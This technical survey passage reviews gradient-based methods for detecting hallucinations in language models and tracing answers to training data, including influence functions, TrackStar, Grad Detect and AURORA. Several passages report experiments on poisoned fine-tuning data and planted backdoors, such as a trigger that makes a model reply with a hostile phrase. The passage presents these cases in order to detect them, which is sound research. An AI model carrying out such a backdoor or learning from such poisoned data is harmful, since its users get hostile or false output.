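The team expected weight gradients to remain useful for questions with a single answer, so they also built ParaGrad. It uses the same entropy weights as SemGrad but takes the gradient for the weights of the output layer. HybridGrad combines the two:

HybridGrad = (1 − e^(−ω̄)) × SemGrad + e^(−ω̄) × ParaGrad

Here ω̄ is the average entropy per token. ParaGrad's weight is 0.90 when ω̄ is 0.1 and 0.37 when ω̄ is 1. The weights don't exactly measure each score's influence, because the two scores can have different typical sizes.

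The experiments used short answers to questions from SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. An automatic measure determined whether each answer matched a reference. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. SAR samples several answers and gives more weight to informative tokens and more representative answers. Log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. This version of ExGrad takes the output-layer gradient for the generated answer alone.

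| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.631 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.750 | 0.838 | 0.605 |
| SAR | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.670 |
| ExGrad | 0.743 | 0.834 | 0.641 |
| ParaGrad | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.670 |
| SemGrad | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.703 |
| HybridGrad | 0.753 | 0.839 | 0.705 |

On SciQ and TriviaQA, gradients gave almost no improvement over the log-likelihood, which needs only a forward pass. The largest improvement was 0.01, by ParaGrad on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, SemGrad beat the log-likelihood by almost 0.10 and beat SAR by 0.03.

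Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA comes from the entropy weights rather than from the choice of gradient. ParaGrad, which differs from ExGrad mainly in using these weights, scored 0.029 higher than ExGrad, and SemGrad scored another 0.033 higher than ParaGrad. The paper does not test a log-likelihood with the same entropy weights, so it is unclear how well a forward pass alone would do.

The results also do not establish that SemGrad's advantage comes from handling several valid answers. TruthfulQA, the only dataset of its kind in the experiments, has many open-ended questions, but it also targets popular misconceptions, which could explain the advantage instead. Testing on questions with many good answers and no common misconception would separate the two explanations.

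The weight-gradient scores did far better on TriviaQA than the squared gradient norm of Grünefeld and colleagues, which averaged 0.52 there. The models and test conditions were different, but part of the gap probably comes from the choice between the gradient of a probability and the gradient of its logarithm. In a model with two possible answers, the gradient of log p has size 1 − p, while the gradient of p has size p(1 − p). When p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient of log p shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, but the gradient of p is 0.09 at both values, so its size can't distinguish the low-confidence answer from the high-confidence one.

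SemGrad is less effective at detecting stubborn hallucinations. The paper describes it as independent of how concentrated the model's output is, but the gradient of log p with respect to a hidden state also depends on the output error, which vanishes as the answer's probability approaches one. The entropy weights then shrink as well. SemGrad will therefore give a low score to a false answer with probability near one, as EPGS does.

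## Tracing an answer back to training examples

EPGS and SemGrad use the gradient for a single question and answer. Training data attribution compares that gradient with the gradients of training examples to estimate which examples pushed the model towards the answer. If the answer is wrong, those examples may show where the mistake came from. The main tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much an estimate depends on each observation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

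### The influence function

The influence of a training example on a query is how much the query's loss would change if someone retrained the model without that example. Retraining once per example would take far too long, so Koh and Liang use the trained weights to estimate the change.

Let L(w) be the loss summed over the training data, with its minimum at w*, and let ℓ(z, w) be the loss on one example z. Adding εℓ(z, w) to the total changes how much z counts in training. At the new minimum, the gradient of the total is zero:

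∇L(w) + ε∇ℓ(z, w) = 0

Close to w*, the first term is approximately H(w − w*), where H is the Hessian of L, because the gradient of L is zero at w* itself. The second term is approximately εg(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the example's loss at w*. Solving for the change in the weights gives

w − w* ≈ −εH⁻¹g(z)

The query's loss then changes by about g(q)ᵀ(w − w*), where g(q) is the query's own gradient. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1, so

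influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive value means the query's loss would rise without the example, so the example supports whichever answer is the target. A negative value means the example works against that answer.

Suppose a model has two weights, the Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Two training examples have gradients of the same length.

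| Example | Gradient | Dot product with the query's gradient | Weight change after removal | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The plain dot products are equal, but B has four times as much influence. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training examples to the removal of one. The loss curves steeply along the first weight, so the other examples would keep that weight nearly in place if A were removed. They constrain the second weight much less, so removing B moves it further.

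Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining on handwritten digits. The two matched closely for a linear classifier. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

The formula is exact only for very small ε, and removing an example is a larger change. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that the estimate can be far off even in linear regression. The true effect is the estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its inputs are. The method therefore underestimates the effect of outliers the most. At a leverage of 0.5, the true effect is twice the estimate.

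### An example's influence on itself

Using the same example as both z and q gives its self-influence, g(z)ᵀH⁻¹g(z), which estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if the model were trained without it. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because the other training examples support a different label, so the model learns the wrong one only from the mislabelled example itself. Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails by switching the labels "spam" and "not spam" on a random 10%. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first uncovered the switched labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first.

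Self-influence has the same form as the Laplace variance, gᵀH⁻¹g, except that g is the gradient of a loss instead of a probability. It therefore approximates the variance of the loss over plausible settings of the weights. Likewise, the influence between two examples approximates the covariance of their losses. In the two-weight example, the variances are 1 for A, 4 for B and 1.25 for the query.

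Self-influence connects attribution with unfamiliarity. For an answer that was never in the training data, it estimates how much the loss would fall if the answer were added. A large value means that the existing data do little to determine the answer. But like EPGS and SemGrad, self-influence is close to zero when the model gives a false answer with near-total confidence.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores training examples by how much the uncertainty about a query would rise without them. For single examples, this score agrees with the classical influence score.

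### Approximations for large models

No one can compute the full inverse Hessian of a large language model, so practical methods replace it with something cheaper.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't use a Hessian. In plain gradient descent, one training step on z with learning rate η changes the query's loss by about −ηg(q)ᵀg(z). TracIn adds up these dot products over checkpoints saved during training. It can therefore pick up examples that mattered early on, when the gradients were larger, but at any one checkpoint it would rate A and B as equal. Its accuracy also depends on how closely its formula matches the actual training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) lists the optimiser, batch composition, data order and learning-rate schedule as sources of mismatch for such methods.

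TRAK, from Park and colleagues in 2023, first multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to make it much shorter. It then builds a substitute for the Hessian, similar to the Fisher matrix, from products of the shortened training gradients. This random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients but loses fine distinctions, which matters when a model has learned facts about many different people and places.

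EK-FAC keeps more of the curvature by starting from a Kronecker-factored approximation, which replaces each layer's block of the Hessian with two smaller factors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the eigenvalues with another pass over the data. It leaves out interactions between weights in different layers and only approximates those within a layer.

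Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. To limit the work, they first selected candidate texts by word overlap with the query (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*). This filter can miss influential texts that share few words with the query. Later papers emphasise different findings from this study. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites the strong role of surface features, while *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites evidence that influence reflects shared reasoning steps on logic problems.

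### Stating a fact and moving a prediction

Fact tracing looks for the training texts behind a model's answer to a factual question. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this for a model with 8 billion weights, using 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". Their method, TrackStar, combines random projection with a substitute for the Hessian that gives less weight to whatever the prompts have in common, such as their wording. It also scales every gradient to the same length, so the scores depend only on the gradients' directions.

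They scored each method by how often a text stating the fact ranked in the top ten, and by how much one extra training step on a retrieved text raised the probability of the correct answer. The main comparison was BM25, a standard text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table covers a search through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

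| Method | Fact stated in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| Plain gradient dot product | 11.4% | 0.35% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | not applicable | 0.52% |

Text search (BM25) was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of the fact, but the texts that TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model. They also had more effect than sentences known to state the fact. The pattern held when Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages of the training data. TrackStar found a passage stating the fact for 51.5% of the prompts and BM25 for 84.5%, but the average rise in probability was 2.11% for TrackStar and 0.83% for BM25.

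The second measure favors gradient methods more than it may appear to. A training step on a text raises an answer's probability when the text's gradient aligns with the answer's, and TrackStar selects texts by a version of that alignment. The measure therefore shows which texts would change the finished model now, and these may not be the texts that taught it the answer. Chang and colleagues chose the measure because they could not feasibly retrain a model of this size without each text. Alignment alone does not guarantee a good result, however, since the plain dot product did worse than BM25.

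TRAK failed partly because it had to search so many sentences. It did well when each query had only 300 distracting sentences, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 for the first correct sentence, but this fell to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to the output function that TRAK uses in place of the loss, and to the fact that it doesn't scale gradients to equal length.

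Sindlinger and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether influential texts contain what the model learned from them. They trained one small model on the full training data and another on the same data without any sentence that had a given property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these items, attribution should identify the removed sentences.

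For grammar, the results depended heavily on the rule. For phrases such as "there are few", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the relevant pattern, but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Many sentences without the pattern were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model to prefer "the boy hurt himself" over "the boy hurt herself".

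For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, in models trained on a general collection of texts, and 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. These shares are far above chance in a pool of more than five million sentences. With a variant of EK-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one part. A model can learn from such sentences that "Paris" is a likely word without learning what it is the capital of.

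Text length also distorted attribution. Scaling gradients to equal magnitude gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text, so fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly. When Chang and colleagues did not scale the gradients, long irrelevant passages ranked highest because their gradients add up over many tokens.

OLMoTrace searches the training data for text that overlaps with the model's output, without using gradients. This is efficient but ignores the model's internal state, and *DataDignity* (2026) warns that the most similar document may not be the one that supplied the crucial fact.

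### The examples behind a wrong answer

Influence can be concentrated in a few training examples or spread over many. Koh and Liang created a case of concentrated influence with hospital records, using a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data had 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

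For one misclassified child, each of the four remaining training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. When the true outcome was used as the target, the child who had not returned supported it and the other three worked against it. Using the model's wrong prediction as the target would have reversed the signs. The model's coefficients alone did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

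Errors in language models usually have less obvious origins. Chang and colleagues took the 1,592 prompts that their model had answered wrongly and searched for texts that supported the wrong answers. For 28.5% of the prompts, at least one of the top ten texts stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais is an actor, which is true, but the answer key had "comedian".

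Most of the wrong answers had only partial support, such as texts that mentioned one of the names. When the model identified the French word "présent" as English, one of the top texts was a website notice repeating "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". Chang and colleagues conclude that the model often guesses from partial information, such as how common an answer is.

This suggests that an answer might be less reliable if none of its influential texts states it. In the full search, TrackStar found a text stating the correct answer for 51.5% of all prompts, compared with 28.5% for the wrong answers. But the first figure includes prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the two figures don't compare right outputs with wrong ones. Using this as a warning sign would also flag many correct answers. For example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye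 died, but the top text was about a different man called Alemayehu.

### Attribution as an error detector

Few experiments have tested whether attribution scores predict errors. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ran one of the closest, reported in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They asked models to answer questions and then state the probability that the answer was right. For each response, they used text search to find ten training examples resembling the question and answer and ten resembling the request for a probability. They then compared the gradients to see which set had more influence on the stated confidence.

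In OLMo2-13B, examples about confidence usually had more influence than examples about the subject, by a ratio of about 1.3 comparisons to 1. In two smaller OLMo models, the subject matter had more influence. When Xia and colleagues separated correct from incorrect answers, they found that OLMo2-13B's stated confidence depended significantly more on the subject matter when the answers were correct. They did not find this in the smaller models. Each data point was a group of answers, so the result does not show that the score can flag a single wrong answer. Xia and colleagues also caution that individual influence estimates are noisy.

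More commonly, researchers start with an answer they know is wrong and look for its source. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 false ones, which replaced silver's chemical symbol with sodium's or Canada with Korea. The models repeated the planted error on 78% to 87% of related questions. For the silver error in Llama-2-7B, the table shows the share of the highest-ranked examples that were planted. Random ranking would give 10%.

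| Method | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 76% | 35% |
| TracIn | 72% | 37% |
| RepT | 99% | 94% |

RepT, the team's own method, joins the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the gradient with respect to the hidden state at the start of the response, then compares these combined vectors by cosine similarity. Both parts improved the results in a related test. But unlike most errors in ordinary training data, the planted examples all concerned the same subject and contained the same false word. A plain text search might have found them too, but the experiment did not include one.

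*DATE-LM* (2025) found that attribution was much worse at locating unsafe training data when the target was the model's own unsafe response instead of a reference answer. This is a problem when a model is in use, because its own response is then usually the only target available.

Two other methods use influence to detect abnormal behaviour without identifying its source. Quinzan and colleagues compute the length of H⁻¹g, the estimated change in the weights from training on the model's own output. In the two-weight example, this length is 0.5 for A and 2 for B. To detect prompts designed to produce insecure code, they average the length over a batch of programming requests and compare it with the average for harmless requests. The AUROC reached 0.98 when such prompts made up a moderate or large share of the batch. Because the test used batches, it does not establish that the score can judge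 a single response.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead measure how well a small set of trusted examples accounts for an output. They vary the weights slightly at random and record how the losses on the output and on the trusted examples vary together. This estimates the same covariance as the influence formula without multiplying any gradients for the output being checked. They usually divide by the standard deviations to get a correlation. In the two-weight example, the correlation is 0.45 between the query and A and 0.89 between the query and B. If every trusted example had a gradient along the first weight only, an output with gradient (0, 1) would have zero correlation with all of them.

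The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. In one, a language model replied with a hostile phrase whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based methods reached 0.761. It did less well on unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, a version that scores images one at a time reached 0.865 on unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 on less similar ones, slightly below the 0.880 and 0.907 of maximum softmax probability (MSP).

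A backdoor response depends on something normal responses do not use, so trusted examples fail to account for it. These examples may account for ordinary factual errors, however. The model that took "présent" for an English word relied on a common and usually useful pattern, and a misconception repeated throughout the training data would have plenty of support. Strong attribution shows that the training data favour an answer, but the answer may still be false.

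### Disputes over what the estimates mean

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) argues that this makes the approximation's results unreliable. The good match that Koh and Liang found for a network with 2,616 weights is weak evidence about networks with billions.

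Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are good approximations of a different quantity. Quinzan and colleagues explain that this quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, describes how the model would change if one example counted for more or less while two penalties kept the model's weights and its predictions on the training data close to their present values. On this view, an influence score describes how sensitive the current model is to an example and does not predict what a model trained from scratch without that example would do.

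The penalty on weight changes adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which also changes the relative influence of examples. In the two-weight example, B has four times as much influence as A without the constant. Adding 1 reduces the ratio to 2.5, and adding 100 reduces it to 1.03, close to the ratio of 1 that the plain dot product gives.

Retraining is an uncertain standard. Two runs on the same data produce different models because the initial weights and the order of the batches vary, and the effect of one example can be smaller than this variation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how a change in the data would shift the distribution of models that training might produce. It derives influence functions from this approach without assuming that the loss is convex, which answers part of the theoretical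 objection. A method can still fail if its approximation of the Hessian is too crude.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), from the group that developed RepT, raised a more specific doubt: a change to individual weights has no clear connection to a particular piece of knowledge, so the size of the change may be a poor indicator of the model's behaviour. In the group's 2025 experiments, 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained a backdoor. Backdoor examples made up between 1% and 5% of the ten that the influence function ranked highest, no better than chance. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute much of this failure to gradient norms that depend on the length of the response. This problem can be partly corrected, and Chang and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues, who both scaled their gradients, showed that attribution can find relevant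 texts in language models.

Finding training texts relevant to an answer does not prove that they caused it. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), TRAK, TracIn and influence functions all gave better-than-chance scores even on untrained networks with random weights. These methods must therefore partly measure resemblance between examples, regardless of what the model learned from them.

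Removing the influential examples and retraining is a stronger test. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, as Sindlinger and colleagues report. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. This is good evidence that influence scores can identify examples a model learned from, at least for grammar in small models.

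## Gradient patterns as signs of hallucination in language models

Most of the scores described so far reduce a gradient to one number, which discards nearly all of its structure. Four methods for language models keep more of that structure by computing many numbers for each answer, usually some for every layer. They then train a classifier on labelled examples to learn which patterns go with wrong answers. The earliest is EGH, from *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The others are GRADE, Grad Detect and *AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026).

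| Method | Target | Where it reads the gradient | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGH | The model's predictions for the same answer with the question present | Last hidden state | The gradient itself and the change in the hidden state |
| GRADE | The model's own answer, or none (entropy) | Feed-forward weights in every layer | One ratio of ranks per layer |
| Grad Detect | "Sure" or "Unfortunately" | Feed-forward weights in every layer | Similarity to average gradients, per layer |
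| AURORA | The answer under test | Attention and feed-forward weights | Skewness and rotation, per weight matrix |

Each block of a language model has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. GRADE and Grad Detect both use the down-projection, the last weight matrix of the feed-forward part, because earlier research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge in the feed-forward parts.

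### Answers that ignore the question

Hu and colleagues reasoned that a model draws less on the question when it hallucinates. EGH therefore runs the model twice on the same answer, once after the question and once with the question blanked out. It then compares the probabilities for each token t of the answer by summing their KL divergences:

D = Σₜ KL(pₜ with the question ‖ pₜ without it)

The main tests used HaluEval, a collection of questions, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer written by ChatGPT. D was lower on average for hallucinated answers, as expected, but its values for the two groups overlapped. A simple classifier that used only D and a similar measure labelled 67.7% of the answers correctly.

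EGH instead keeps two vectors, one for the change in the last hidden state between the two runs and one for the gradient of D with respect to that state. It adds them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, averages over the answer's tokens and passes the result to a three-layer network. This raised accuracy to 97.2% when Llama 2 7B processed the answers.

Little of that improvement seems to depend on the gradient. On HaluEval's dialogue examples, the change in the hidden state gave 76.5% by itself, the gradient gave 74.2%, and the two together gave 77.4%. If the last hidden state feeds directly into the output scores, the earlier formula for the last activation vector also gives this gradient without a backward pass. In this case, p and t stand for the probabilities without and with the question, respectively.

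The theoretical argument for using the gradient has a gap. Hu and colleagues derive it from a first-order approximation to D around the blanked-out question. But D is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero and the first-order term vanishes. In practice, they compute the gradient from the difference between two real outputs. This gradient is not zero, but it is not the term in the approximation.

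EGH reached 83.0% accuracy on ChatGPT's responses to general requests. Only 815 of the 5,000 responses contained hallucinations, so a detector that accepted every response would have reached about 83.7%.

### How many directions a correction would take

GRADE, by Wang and colleagues, estimates whether a model has the knowledge to answer a question. It treats the gradient as the correction the model would need and measures how many independent directions that correction involves.

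The ordinary rank of a matrix counts independent directions but gives faint ones as much weight as strong ones. The stable rank divides the strength of each direction by that of the strongest and adds up the results. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.2, although the ordinary rank is 3. (When GRADE uses the model's answer as the target, it squares the fractions first.) The feature for each layer is

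rank ratio = stable rank of the gradient / stable rank of the hidden states

Wang and colleagues interpret this as the share of the activated knowledge that would need updating, but the formula allows a simpler reading. The gradient for the down-projection is the sum, over all tokens, of an error signal multiplied by a hidden state. Before computing the rank, GRADE projects the gradient onto the hidden states and corrects for their geometry. If the tokens' hidden states are linearly independent, these steps remove the hidden states and leave only the error signals. Two tokens with error signals (1, 0) and (2, 0) then give a stable rank of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 2. The numerator therefore measures how varied the error signals for different tokens are. Experiments are needed to determine whether this variety indicates missing knowledge.

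Dividing by the rank of the hidden states makes the score less sensitive to the length of the input. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, Wang and colleagues found that input length had a correlation of 0.59 with the rank of the hidden states, 0.36 with the rank of the gradient and 0.18 with the ratio.

To create labels, they usually sampled ten answers to each question. They called a question answerable if about 80% or more of the answers were right, and unanswerable if about 20% or fewer were. Questions in between belong to neither group, which makes the task easier than judging every question. A five-layer network then predicted the label from the ratios. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, with the total entropy of the model's token predictions as a baseline that needs no labels.

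| Questions | GRADE before answering | GRADE after answering | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.888 | 0.841 | 0.643 |
| TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.774 | 0.691 |
| HotpotQA | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.607 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.751 | 0.778 | 0.728 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.893 | 0.496 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.841 | 0.962 | 0.704 |

The version that runs before the model answers did better on the two sets of simple factual questions, while the version that uses the answer did better on the other four sets, most of which require several steps of reasoning. Results for two other models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, followed the same pattern with one exception.

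Even the version that uses the answer is trained on labels that describe the question. It predicts whether the model usually answers the question correctly. The experiments do not test whether it can detect an occasional wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right.

### Comparing gradients with typical cases

Grad Detect compares the direction of a question's gradient with the average directions for questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. Earlier, *GradSafe* (2024) used a similar comparison to screen for unsafe requests, with "Sure" as the reply to every request.

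Kamat and colleagues had the model answer each question by choosing the most probable token at each step. A second language model compared each response with the known answer and assigned the response to one of the three categories. The team checked 500 of these labels by hand and agreed with nearly all of them. They then removed examples from the larger categories so that all three were the same size.

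To compute the gradients, they replace the model's response with "Sure" or "Unfortunately". The loss is the negative log-probability of that reply, averaged over its tokens if there are several. A backward pass gives the gradient for the down-projection in each layer, and averaging over the questions in a category gives a reference gradient r for that category and layer. The features for a new question with gradient g are the cosine similarities

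cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (‖g‖ ‖r‖)

Suppose the reference for correct answers in one layer is (1, 0) and the reference for incorrect answers is (0, 1). A gradient of (12, 5) has cosine similarities of 0.92 and 0.38 to these references, so it resembles the correct cases. A gradient of (5, 12) has the same similarities in reverse, so it resembles the incorrect ones. Both gradients have a length of 13, so the usual norm could not distinguish them.

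A model with 36 layers gives 108 similarities per question, three for each layer. The language model stays unchanged while a small four-layer transformer takes these similarities as a sequence, ordered by depth, and predicts the category. This transformer can therefore learn combinations, such as a high similarity in one layer and a low one in another.

Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. They used four question sets, one of which, PopQA, contains questions about obscure people and things. They trained a separate detector for each combination of model and question set. The table shows the range across the models.

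| Questions | Right or wrong, accuracy | Right or wrong, AUROC | Answers or declines, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.2–77.8% | 0.81–0.86 | 96.2–99.5% |
| SciQ | 71.3–75.9% | 0.78–0.84 | 95.8–99.3% |
| PopQA | 73.0–77.5% | 0.80–0.86 | 95.2–99.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.9–77.4% | 0.80–0.86 | 94.4–98.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.81, and the highest output probability had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.79. Neither method uses labels for training. A probe trained on hidden states also scored lower than Grad Detect.

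A detector with an accuracy of about 75% still raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the detector correctly classifies 75% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones. It flags 75 of the wrong answers but also 225 of the 900 right ones, so only a quarter of the flagged answers are wrong.

The exact figures also warrant caution. Kamat and colleagues describe using half their data to build the references and the other half to train the classifier, but they do not describe a separate test set. The results are also unusually regular. For all eleven models, accuracy on TruthfulQA is 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points below accuracy on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the standard error of each accuracy on it should be at least 1.5 points, and the gap should vary more between models than it does.

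### What a fixed reply can reveal

The gradient in Grad Detect does not depend on the answer the model gives. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" on one attempt and "Sydney" on the next, both answers get the same score. The method predicts whether the model is likely to fail on a question, but it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. HaluEval pairs every question with one good answer and one bad one, so the method could do no better than chance on it.

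Gradients computed with a fixed reply contain some information about the model's likely answer. The output error is p − t, where t stands for the fixed reply and p holds the model's probabilities for the first token of its response. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, the error includes that 0.9 whether the fixed reply is "Sure" or "Unfortunately". This may help explain why the choice of reply hardly mattered when Kamat and colleagues trained classifiers on twelve combinations of replies and reference categories. The classifiers' accuracies differed by less than two points.

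The classifier may also be learning which kinds of questions are hard. Models make more mistakes about obscure people than famous people, and a gradient computed from the question will reflect its topic and wording. A classifier trained on the question text would show how much of the accuracy comes from this, but the comparison does not include one.

The near-perfect results on whether a model will answer at all are less surprising given that "Sure" and "Unfortunately" are typical openings for an acceptance and a refusal, so their gradients should differ when the model is about to decline. The probability of "Unfortunately", which needs only a forward pass, might work almost as well, but Kamat and colleagues compared Grad Detect with other methods only on right and wrong answers. A refusal is also easy to recognise once the model has produced it, so predicting one is useful mainly for saving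 the computation needed to generate it.

Kamat and colleagues' results indicate that the useful signal is spread far beyond the final five layers, although they write that those layers hold over 97% of it. On TriviaQA, the last five layers kept 98% to 99% of the full accuracy, but the first five kept about 97%. These percentages overstate how well small subsets of layers perform, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. For Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy was 76.2% with all layers, 75.1% with the last five and 74.0% with the first five, so the last five kept 96% of the improvement over guessing and the first five kept 92%.

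The error signal that reaches the first five layers also depends on every later layer, so this does not mean that the first five layers themselves contain information about whether the answer will be right.

### How an update would change the weights

AURORA uses the answer being tested as its target, so it can give different scores to two answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues compare each weight matrix with the matrix that would result from one training step towards the answer. They expect a fabricated answer to disturb the structure of the existing weights more than a faithful one would. In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on hallucinated answers and, separately, on correct ones. Fine-tuning on the hallucinated answers changed the directions of the weights more, especially in later layers.

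To make the gradients cheaper, they use LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices A and B whose product, times a constant s, is added to W. A starts with random values and B starts at zero. If g is the gradient for W, the gradient for B is s g Aᵀ. While B is still zero, the estimated change in W is therefore proportional to

g AᵀA

This is the part of the gradient that lies along the random directions in A. The main experiments use 16 of these directions, so most of the full gradient doesn't affect the features.

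Some features measure whether the step would affect all parts of the matrix evenly. AURORA computes the cosine similarity between each row of W and the same row of G, then takes the skewness of these values, a measure of how lopsided they are. It does the same for the columns. A few large changes make the skewness negative, because a larger change lowers the similarity. For example, if four rows have a similarity of 1.0 and a fifth has 0.9, the skewness is −1.5. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe the skew in this case as positive, but this does not affect the results, because the classifier learns from labels what each sign means.

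The remaining feature, the rotation ratio, uses a decomposition of W into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with its own strength. Seen along these directions, W is a diagonal matrix with the strengths on the diagonal. The rotation ratio measures how much of G lies off the diagonal:

rotation ratio = size of the off-diagonal part / total size

Suppose W has strengths of 3 and 1. A step that changes only the strengths gives a ratio of zero. A step that adds 0.1 in each off-diagonal position gives 0.141/3.165, or about 0.045.

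The rotation ratio also depends on the gradient's size. All the off-diagonal entries come from the training step, which is tiny (typical ratios are below 0.002), so doubling the gradient almost doubles the ratio. It hardly changes the skewness, which is therefore closer to a pure measure of the gradient's pattern.

A classifier with 16 layers of 4,096 units, or roughly 250 million weights, takes all the features as input. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 8,000 labelled answers and tested AURORA on four language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers. When training and test answers came from the same collection, AURORA reached 96% to 99% on HaluEval, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and 85% to 92% on SQuAD. HARP, a detector based on hidden states, had a slightly higher average for all four models.

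These figures are not comparable with the 71% to 78% for Grad Detect, because Grad Detect predicts a model's own errors from the question, while AURORA judges answers supplied to it. The answers in HaluEval come from ChatGPT, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain where the wrong answers in the other three collections came from. Some wrong answers may be easy to recognise because of how they were produced.

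Early layers were less useful here than in Grad Detect. With Llama 3 8B and only feed-forward weights, accuracy on HaluEval was 89.0% for early blocks and 95.6% for late ones. How widely the signal is spread across layers therefore depends on the features as well as the model.

### Why training helps

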